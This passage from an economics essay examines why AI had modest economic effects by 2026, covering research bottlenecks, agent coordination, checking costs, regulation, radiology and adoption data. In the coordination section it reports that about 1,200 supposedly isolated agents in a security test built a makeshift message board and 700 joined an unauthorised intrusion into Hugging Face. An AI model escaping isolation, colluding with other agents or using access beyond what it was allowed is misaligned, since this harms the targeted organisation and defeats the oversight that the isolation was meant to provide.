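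Mathematics is also the field where AI faces the fewest obstacles. It needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof against formal rules. But a predicted protein function has to be confirmed in a living system, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Benjamin Jones's model allows enormous gains in pure mathematics, so the proofs of 2026 are no evidence against it.

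Drug research has more varied tasks. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, separates choosing which disease target to pursue, choosing a mechanism for treating it, and finding a molecule that works. There are about 10⁶⁰ druglike molecules, and AI is best at searching a huge space for something with a clear measure of success. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) reports that Claude designed proteins that bound to 14 of 15 targets, each of which would have taken a specialist weeks or months. But a protein that binds to its target is only a drug candidate, and researchers still have to test it in animals and then in patients. James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds automated virtual laboratories, told Hall that robots can so far do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry.

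### More ideas than scientists can test

The broadest evidence on what AI has done for scientists is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, against about 25% who said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking what the AI had produced.

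Science can speed up even as the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. A laboratory that used to think of ten hypotheses a year and test five may now think of 30 and test seven, so its backlog grows faster even though it tests more. The gain is larger if AI also helps it choose the most promising seven. The survey recorded the impressions of people recruited through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI.

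Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial. The company recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them two months of Claude Code, its programming agent. After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. A bottleneck after the analysis stage would produce this result, but so would a simple delay, because a social science paper often takes more than a year. The comparison probably understates what the tool can do, since many people in the control group used AI too. For data analysis, 35% of the control group used it, compared with 42% of those given Claude Code.

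If AI does produce many more papers, knowledge may not grow in proportion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that scientists have published ever more papers without making correspondingly more progress. Scientists can absorb only so much, and a large number of new results may direct their attention to familiar topics. AI can also predict well without explaining anything, as astronomers once predicted the planets' positions with a model that put the Earth at the centre. Paper counts are therefore a bad measure of AI's contribution, but that contribution could still be large, since an AI that could read everything might relieve the shortage of attention.

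Judgement about what to study may be harder to automate. The physicist Matthew Schwartz worked with Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude then found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Schwartz (2026) writes in *Claude-shaped science* that many of these connections were correct but scientifically unremarkable until he worked with experts who knew which questions mattered in their fields.

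### When feedback outruns the bottlenecks

AI research could escape many of these limits, because much of it consists of writing and testing software. In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still better machine, a process researchers now call recursive self-improvement. Aschenbrenner thinks people need only automate AI research, because the automated researchers would then solve the remaining problems, including robotics.

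Under the idea production function, if improvements in *Z* raise research effort *R* by the same proportion, the growth rate becomes proportional to *Z*^φ, and such a loop speeds up when φ is above zero. This condition holds for chips. Over four decades, the number of transistors on a chip rose about a millionfold while research effort rose 18-fold, which implies that φ is about 0.8. If AI running on those chips did all the research, a millionfold increase in computing could supply far more than 18 times as much research. For the economy as a whole, φ is near −2, so research effort would have to grow more than three times as fast as productivity for progress to accelerate.

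In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine several feedback loops. Progress in one research field helps others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth explodes if the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of tasks in other sectors makes output infinite within six years. They report that this result holds despite bottlenecks if further tasks are automated fast enough. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration on its own at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

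The simulation shows that weak links do not rule out explosive growth in principle. It is much weaker as a forecast, because the two sides disagree about how fast AI will take over further tasks. Even software research depends on computer chips. A laboratory has to train a model to learn whether a new training method works, and a million AI researchers would be competing for the same chips. They could partly offset this shortage by choosing better experiments and using less computing power for each one.

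AI already does part of the work. In a survey from late 2025, employees at Anthropic said they used Claude in 60% of their work and it made them 50% more productive, two to three times the gain they had reported a year earlier. The survey predates the much stronger models of 2026. It also relies on employees' own estimates of their productivity, and AI could make engineers much faster at writing code without making AI itself improve much faster.

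Narayanan (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as the main exception to his view. In his July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he argued that AI will spread like earlier technologies "unless and until" such a discontinuity arrives. He takes that prospect seriously but still expects no sudden mass joblessness from anything a company achieves in the laboratory.

A review of growth models by Trammell and Korinek partly supports him. They find that automating research alone may not transform growth, whereas fully automating production would raise it dramatically. Self-improving AI would therefore affect the economy most by producing machines that could do physical work, including laboratory work. Even then, some experiments would stay slow. A trial to measure whether cancer patients survive for five years takes at least five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign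 that reliably predicts survival.

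## Organisations, rules and the checking of AI's work

AI cannot yet fit a kitchen or shorten a five-year cancer trial to one year. People may also keep doing some tasks that AI has learned to do. A company may be unable to coordinate a thousand AI agents or have nobody free to check their work, or the law may require a person's signature. While these obstacles last, they limit output just as a missing skill would.

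### When AI agents work badly together

A firm sells the joint product of many people, so an AI that outperforms each employee individually can still do worse than the firm. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) build a model of the AI transition on this idea in *Organizing Intelligence*. They distinguish competence, which is skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which is the ability to work with others.

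They begin with a question made famous by the economist Ronald Coase: why doesn't one giant firm employ everybody? A larger firm can divide work more finely, but its staff spend more time in meetings, details get lost in handovers, and teams drift toward their own goals. In their main example, a firm with *m* workers has

output per worker = *L* × e^(φ*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

Here *L* is the firm's competence, *c* is its average coordination, and φ, set at 1.75, is the gain from dividing work. The middle factor rises quickly and then levels off, while the last factor keeps falling as long as *c* is below 1. The two effects balance at the firm's best size, *m* = φ/(1 − *c*) − 1.

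| Coordination, *c* | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.97 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The formula for a firm's size does not include the AI's competence, so more competent AI makes a firm more productive but gives it no reason to grow. Better coordination does increase the firm's size, slightly at first and enormously as the measure of coordination nears 1. Above 1, each extra copy of the AI makes the others more productive, and one AI firm ends up supplying any sufficiently large market. Imas and his colleagues call this breaking the "Coasean ceiling". They say regulation, limited capacity and competition between AI suppliers would probably prevent it in practice, and that their results are not forecasts.

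The example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The model averages each person's two skills in a way that penalises the weaker one, so a coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills and has a competence of 5. Copies of one AI model all have the same weaknesses, so they gain no such benefit from teaming up. An AI that matches the average person, at about 1.7, is therefore less competent than a balanced human team.

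Such an AI can still cut that team's pay. All fourteen people keep their jobs when it arrives, but the specialists' wage falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and the coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, where 1 is the cost of running one copy of the AI. The workers had earned far more than the 0.25 they could get elsewhere because they were scarce. Anyone can add AI copies at the cost of computing power, so output expands and its price falls by nearly a third. Both wages are still above 0.25, so nobody leaves. This is why Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment or market structure.

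Employment falls once wages drop to what people could get elsewhere, and it may fall all at once after a small improvement in AI. In one run of the model, where people can get 1 elsewhere, all twelve specialists keep working until the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85. AI-only firms then become cheaper, and every human-only firm disappears. In another run, firms that mix people and AI shed their specialists gradually. The model doesn't include time, but real firms would take time to close and customers would take time to switch.

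Current AI seems to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate that output rises with the number of agents to the power of 0.48 to 0.68, so doubling the agents multiplies output by only 1.4 to 1.6. Noam Brown of OpenAI attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents coordinating with one another. However, the estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, and agents did coordinate, in an unwelcome way, during a security test in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated set up a makeshift message board, and 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face.

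This is a plausible but unproven explanation of the quiet economy of 2026. Nobody has measured human firms and AI teams on the same scale, and the model's value of 0.75 for coders and writers is an assumption. The explanation also gives little reason to expect a lasting ceiling, since laboratories can train AI to coordinate.

### When nobody has time to check

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the bottleneck is checking AI's work. It compares the cost of automating each task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verification falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and on how long mistakes take to show. The two costs divide work into four zones, shown here with an example of each.

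| | People can afford to check | People cannot afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: a short piece of code | Runaway risk zone: a 30-year investment plan |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: rewiring a house | Pure tacit zone: bringing up a child |

As automation gets cheaper, more tasks move into the top row, many of them on the right. The main result is that AI's output can grow exponentially while the value people get from it stays limited by how much they can verify. Catalini and colleagues think this explains why AI first caught on in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a user can judge the output in seconds.

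Suppose a law firm has five partners who can each check 20 contracts a day, or 100 in total. If AI drafts 10,000 contracts a day, the firm must either send out only the 100 its partners can check or send out contracts that nobody has read.

Competition favours sending out unchecked work, because a firm collects its fees at once while clients discover the faults years later. In the worst case described by Catalini and his co-authors, a "Hollow Economy", measured output explodes while its real usefulness collapses. A shortage of checking therefore keeps growth low only if people insist on checking. If they don't, growth could be fast and partly worthless. In February 2026, Catalini and his co-authors also expected AI to transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months.

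They also expect people who can check AI's work to become scarcer. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing its routine parts, which AI automates first, and senior staff turn their expertise into training data for the systems that replace them.

Checking slows work less than the contract example suggests, because people rarely need to check everything. If the partners spend three days checking 300 of the 10,000 contracts, chosen at random, and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors is very probably below 1%. Where formal rules exist, a computer can do the checking, as it did for the Navier–Stokes proof. Sampling fails for faults that are rare and catastrophic, or that the reviewer cannot see. Catalini and colleagues warn that asking a second AI to review the first helps less than it seems to, because the two may share blind spots. The need for checking should therefore hold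 back AI's work on medicines and bridges for much longer than its work on marketing copy.

### Half the economy in slow sectors

Tyler Cowen is optimistic about AI, but he expects it to raise annual American growth by only about half a percentage point, from 2% to 2.5%. Much of his case rests on the size of the sectors that he thinks will use it badly. In 2024 he told Patel that government consumption is about 18% of the economy, health care almost 20% and education 6 to 7%, and that adding nonprofits brings the total to half. He called these numbers guesses. The true total is probably lower because the sectors overlap. A state school, for example, belongs to both government and education.

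These organisations can find uses for AI as easily as anyone else, but they face little danger if they don't use it. A software company that ignores a cheaper way of working loses its customers. When a charity does its job poorly, its donors may not find out for many years, Cowen writes in a column carried by the Butler Eagle. He guesses that replacing the institutions that fail to use AI will take around 30 years.

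Law also slows AI's economic effects. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) imagines AI producing ten times as many good ideas for drugs. He argues that the rate of drug approval would still limit progress until the regulator changes. Planning rules can also delay the power stations that AI needs, and Cowen thought new American nuclear plants might take ten years or more. He also expects a "massive fight" with people who see the benefits of AI but don't want to live in the world it creates, and he does not predict who will win. More intelligence does not always help, either. Cowen told Patel that most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, though the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce.

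Slow sectors alone cannot hold growth to the 2.5% that Cowen's forecast implies. Suppose they make up half the economy and keep growing by 2% a year, while AI raises growth in the other, more competitive half to 10%. Total growth starts at 6%. If the two halves substitute poorly for each other (σ = 0.5) and no workers move between them, spending shifts to the slow half, and growth falls to 4.6% after ten years and 3.4% after 20. That is a strong drag, but growth is still well above 2.5%. For growth to be 2.5% from the start, AI would have to raise growth in the competitive half by only one percentage point, to 3%. Cowen's forecast therefore assumes that AI does little even for firms under heavy pressure to use it. He calls the forecast "very much a guess", and he stood by it in a keynote summarised in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026).

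He also said in an interview with the software company Sana (Sana Labs' *Tyler Cowen*) that he would raise his estimate immediately if inefficient institutions rushed to adopt AI. He sees "no logical barrier" to that but thinks it highly unlikely. Jack Clark told him on Conversations with Tyler that it would be surprisingly easy to get AI into even the hard parts of government, and that the question would then be political will. They agreed that national security agencies would move fast. Slow sectors also need not keep expanding. According to Brookings' *Why is spending on health care slowing?*, over the past decade or so health care's share of GDP has, for the first time, grown more slowly in the United States than in other rich countries taken together.

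### Ten years of radiology

Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that it was "completely obvious" that AI would outdo radiologists within five years, or ten at most. AI did so on some narrow tests within a year. CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

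Yet the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) for *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. Mousa's slightly earlier figure of $520,000 was 48% above the 2015 level, although inflation accounts for most of that rise. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5% growth in radiology jobs between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Hospitals also need people to run the scanners, and *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Mike Jones and Patrick O'Donnell, 2026) puts the San Francisco Bay Area's shortage of imaging technologists at 600.

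Some of the reasons are technical. Most radiology models look for a single finding in a single type of scan, and their performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply the training data. Reading images took only 36% of radiologists' time in a 2012 study of three hospitals. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down because somebody has to check which alerts are false.

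When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive at X-rays and 98% more productive at CT scans within a year. But faster scans also led doctors to order more of them. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

Even without these obstacles, legal and insurance rules would limit the use of software to read scans without a physician. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of assistive software to show only that it matches existing products, but makers of autonomous software must prove that it will reject any scan outside its competence. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses made by software alone, since one faulty program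 can harm many patients.

*Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these protections make radiology a poor guide to the rest of the economy. It examined ten randomly chosen AI radiology products and found none that patients could legally use by themselves. It adds that training places limit the number of radiologists, so a fall in demand would reduce their pay before it reduced their numbers. Their pay has not fallen, which suggests that demand has not either, though the law itself creates part of that demand. Machines can take over work quickly where no such rules apply. According to Mousa, they make 94% of content-moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram.

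A bigger limitation of the radiology case is that the software radiologists use is narrow, whereas AGI could read every kind of scan, write the report and discuss it with the surgeon. Herpfer says most jobs are reasonably safe "as long as" AI does not make the leap to something like AGI. Radiology shows that rules can hold for a decade while software covers a minor part of a job, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would hold if software covered nearly all of it.

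### When delay protects people

An older episode from the same field shows the harm that weak rules can do. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Medicare began paying an extra $7 per screening for its use in 2001, and by 2010 doctors were using it for about 74% of American mammograms. A study of 430,000 mammograms at 43 clinics found that clinics which adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies without detecting more cancer. Medicare didn't stop the extra payment until 2018.

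Keeping a doctor in charge did not solve the problem and may have hidden it. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group reading the same films without the prompts found 68%. Many in the first group seem to have taken a film without prompts to be free of cancer. A rule requiring human review can slow AI down without making anyone safer if the reviewer simply trusts the machine.

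Friction protects people when whoever chooses the AI does not bear the consequences of its mistakes, and when the mistakes take years to come to light. Both were true of the mammogram software. Clinics collected the fee, while patients had the biopsies. Requiring evidence that the software worked in ordinary clinics would have delayed a useless product. Friction is wasteful when a rule stays in place despite good evidence that AI is safer, or prevents anyone from gathering that evidence.

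Schools are a harder case, because pupils write essays in order to learn, and using AI to write them faster can defeat the purpose. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* reports that the two largest American school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. The bans will have little effect on GDP soon, since GDP doesn't include pupils' essays.

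Other uses, such as explaining a topic or setting practice questions, may well help pupils learn. A temporary ban is reasonable while schools find out which uses work, but a permanent ban would also block the good uses.

### Whether large gains wear rules down

The more AI could save, the more an employer gains by getting a rule changed. A hospital with 20 radiologists on average pay spends $11.4 million a year on them. If reading scans is 36% of their work, software that read every scan would free up about $4 million worth of their time a year. In the spring of 2026 Mitchell Katz, head of New York's public hospital system, the largest in the country, said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". He made this conditional on being ready to take on "the regulatory challenge", TechSpot reports.

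The same sums also give those who benefit from the rule more reason to defend it. Katz's own doctors objected, and their union, in Doctors Council (2026), urged him to "value healers over algorithms". The head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. A profession whose members earn $571,000 has a lot to lose and is easy to organise, whereas each patient or taxpayer would save only a little. Large gains therefore make a fight over the rule more likely, but they don't determine the outcome.

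Foreign competition puts more pressure on rules in industries whose products can be imported. If one country forbids its carmakers to use AI designers, buyers can import cars from a country that allows them. Most people, however, need schools and emergency departments near home. Cowen's slow sectors mostly face little foreign competition, except for defence, where falling behind other countries could be disastrous. Evidence from abroad could still influence rules in the other slow sectors. For example, an American regulator would find it hard to ignore ten years of AI safely reading medical scans without human review in another country.

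New firms can avoid the habits of old ones more easily than they can avoid the law. Imas and colleagues cite research showing that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than comparable ones and have fewer layers of management. A new hospital could be designed around AI, but it would still need Medicare funding and an insurer. Digital Diagnostics sells IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. The company gets around the insurance problem by covering a clinic's damages if the software errs when used as the FDA prescribes. Catalini and colleagues expect many AI companies to sell insured results in this way.

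Liability will thus probably become less of an obstacle wherever somebody can measure AI's error rate and put a price on it. Better training should improve coordination between agents, and better tools and sampling should ease much of the checking. Regulators could also use AI to review applications faster.

Better AI does not remove the reasons for licensing rules or for wanting a human teacher or doctor. A licence protects its holder's income, and some patients will want a person to give them bad news however well a machine could do it. Such rules could limit growth for as long as voters choose to keep them. But because of Baumol's cost disease, a scan that a doctor must read would become increasingly expensive relative to other things, and the rule would last only if voters kept supporting it as that price rose.

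## What AI has changed in the economy so far

Rules and habits hold AI back only where it can already do the work, and until recently it could complete few paid jobs from start to finish. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. In October 2025, reviewers judged the best agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its new model in November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

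A rise in the success rate like this can save clients nothing at first and a lot later. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, and trying AI first costs $30, mostly for someone's time to check the result. If the client hires the freelancer whenever AI fails, trying AI first raises the average cost of a project to $225 at a success rate of 2.5%, but lowers it to $147 at 41.3%. The client breaks even at 15%.

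These savings are too recent to show up in the 2026 economic statistics, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 only on 9 November. The table gives only about 21% for two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The index also leaves out work that involves teamwork or talking to the client along the way.

### More code, but fewer extra products

Programmers took up AI early, so software is a good place to look for its effect on a whole business. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month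 in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

AI may not have caused all of that increase, because other things at the company changed too. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. By this measure, AI raised output by about 46%. Starting to use it raised output by only about 12%, and the rest of the gain came as developers used it more. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but the most productive developers may choose to use AI more.

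Within nine months, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Deep use of AI can therefore grow very quickly where an employer wants it and pays for it. Few employers are as keen as this company, which set no limit on AI spending. He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

The company did not reverse a larger share of its code changes than before, which is some evidence that quality held up. But it had 3.1 times as many pull requests and only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on only 21%, down from 39%. Catalini and colleagues predicted this kind of pressure on human checking. If the AI that writes the code and the AI that reviews it miss the same faults, those faults would not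 show up in the number of reversals for some time.

More pull requests also do not necessarily mean more software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. For developers who adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the estimated gain shrank at each stage.

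| Stage of production | Output after adopting AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks because every stage combines the code that arrives from the previous stage with human effort, such as deciding what to build or testing whether it works. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25. Putting that into the formula for weak links, with equal weights and a fixed amount of human effort, gives a rough idea of what happens:

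- If 2.8 times as much code enters a stage, the stage's output rises 1.24 times.
- If that output enters a second stage of the same kind, final output rises 1.10 times.
- If an unlimited amount of code enters the first stage, the two figures are 1.26 and 1.10.

After two stages, nearly tripling the amount of code with AI has almost the same effect as making it unlimited. Actual releases rose more than in this example, partly because AI agents also do some of the later work. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and all the tools together by 30%, so better AI has already eased the bottleneck a little.

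This is among the best direct evidence for weak links, but it doesn't prove that they are permanent. Demirer and colleagues calculated the 0.25 from the shrinking gains, so it describes the pattern but isn't separate evidence of the cause. A delay could produce a similar pattern, since a project a developer starts this month may not be ready for release until next year.

The gain shrinks again when software reaches customers. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But in all four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. These figures leave out software that companies write for themselves, which can also save money.

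### How many firms use AI, and how much

By November 2026 a quarter of American firms were using AI, according to a survey the US Census Bureau sends to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the results. The share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 and 25.0% in the period ending on 1 November.

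Older figures are lower partly because the Census Bureau asked a narrower question. Until November 2025 it asked only whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% said yes by the end of that period (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order, and now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence". The new form defines this as what people used to call AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

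Large firms are much more likely to use AI than smaller ones, and 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees do. Use also varies greatly by industry. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), about 40% of firms in the information sector and 14% in retail used AI in May.

If adoption follows the logistic S-curve and every firm eventually adopts, the rise over the past year implies a speed, *b*, of about 0.5 a year. Half of all firms would then be using AI by about the end of 2028, six years after ChatGPT's release, and half of the largest firms would be using it in 2027. Both times are shorter than the 7.8-year average Mansfield found for earlier technologies, though within his range.

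Other surveys give much higher numbers because they count different things. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) compares three American figures from the end of 2025: 18% of firms, 41% of workers, and 78% in a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The last figure weights each firm by its number of employees, so if an executive at a bank with 40,000 staff reports any use of AI, all 40,000 count. The share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs grew fairly slowly, from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data*, 2026).

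Most of this use is still shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census study from the winter of 2025–26, found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer areas of the business, such as marketing or IT. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, not to take them over. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was just 1.5 hours a week.

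These figures help explain why national productivity has not jumped. Workers used AI for about 5.7% of their tasks at the end of 2025, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). If those tasks take up 5.7% of working time and AI cuts that time by a quarter, it saves 1.4% of all working time. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT came out, that would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, even if people turned every saved minute into extra output.

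### Jobs and pay

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) is the best-known early study of AI's effect on pay. In it, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that seemed exposed to AI, including teaching, accounting and software development. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out an average effect larger than about 1%. The study was careful, but it tested the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could do far less than the agents now on sale.

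Firms still reported little change at the start of 2026. According to Tabarrok, the Census Bureau asked businesses between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Only 2.3% of firms reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease, while the rest reported no change. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while their employees expected a small increase in jobs.

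Young workers may be an exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to track employment by age and occupation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed ones. There was no such decline among older workers in the same occupations, and pay had barely changed. If AI was the cause, it affected hiring before wages, the opposite of what Imas's model predicts.

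It is hard to be sure that AI was the cause. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, which would have hurt young programmers anyway. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole, but a firm short of money may stop hiring juniors first, which that adjustment would not capture.

The surveys do not rule out such an effect. An employer that leaves a junior post empty may not notice any effect of AI on its total staff, and young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that job cuts are more common at firms that use AI in more parts of the business and invest more in reorganising around it. The average effect may therefore be small largely because few firms have done this.

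### Building data centres and using AI

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). In one sense this is the start of an AI boom, but much of the extra growth came from building AI rather than using it.

A data centre counts as investment while its owner is building it, so it raises GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Statisticians subtract imported equipment because other countries produced it. A $10 billion data centre that contains $6 billion of foreign chips adds $4 billion to GDP. Using AI raises GDP only when it helps people produce more, which may be years later.

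The government's first estimate put total growth for the third quarter at 3.4%. Business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, with computers and related equipment up 37.4% and software up 9.6% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Business investment is about a seventh of GDP, so it contributed roughly 1.8 percentage points of the 3.4%. That contribution includes some investment unrelated to AI and doesn't subtract imported chips.

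Building data centres can also displace other activity. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) attributes part of a 3.3% fall in housing investment to competition from data centres, though Wiseman blames high mortgage rates. Consumer spending grew by 3.8%, so economic growth did not depend on AI investment alone.

Labour productivity is a better measure of whether AI is helping people to work. In the US, it rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Single quarters are erratic, and the increase over the whole year was 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). The later upward revision to GDP should raise the yearly figure to about 2.4%, if the hours-worked figures don't change.

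Productivity growth of 2.4% would be 0.8 points above the average since 2007 and close to the average for the six decades before that. Based on the rough estimate of time saved, AI could account for half a point of that growth. But productivity growth often differs from its average by a point for a year or so without any new technology. The investment boom may also have helped, because businesses that design chips or sell servers produce a great deal per worker. In October, Stephen Messer, who co-founded an AI company, was still repeating Solow's complaint about computers, writing in Messer (2026), *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, that the productivity statistics "show almost nothing". That is too strong given the third-quarter figures, though they do not show that AI caused the improvement.

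If AI is replacing workers on a large scale, the share of output that goes to them should fall. This labour share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the unit's price. Newsroom America reports that unit labour costs fell at an annual rate of 0.7% in the third quarter, while prices across the economy rose at a rate of about 2%. The labour share must therefore have fallen by roughly 0.7% in three months, or about 0.4 percentage points. But it had already been declining since around 2000, and it usually drops when productivity jumps because wages take time to catch up.

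### What interest rates imply

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in a widely read 2023 essay that interest rates might reveal an AI boom before it begins, because rates depend partly on what people expect. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Firms also want to borrow to build for the coming boom. With more borrowers and fewer savers, real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, have to rise.

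A standard formula expresses the idea:

real interest rate = δ + γ × expected growth in consumption per person

Here δ measures impatience, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If δ is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. Roytburg reports Halperin's similar rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to real rates. Fear of an AI catastrophe would also push rates up, because people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save.

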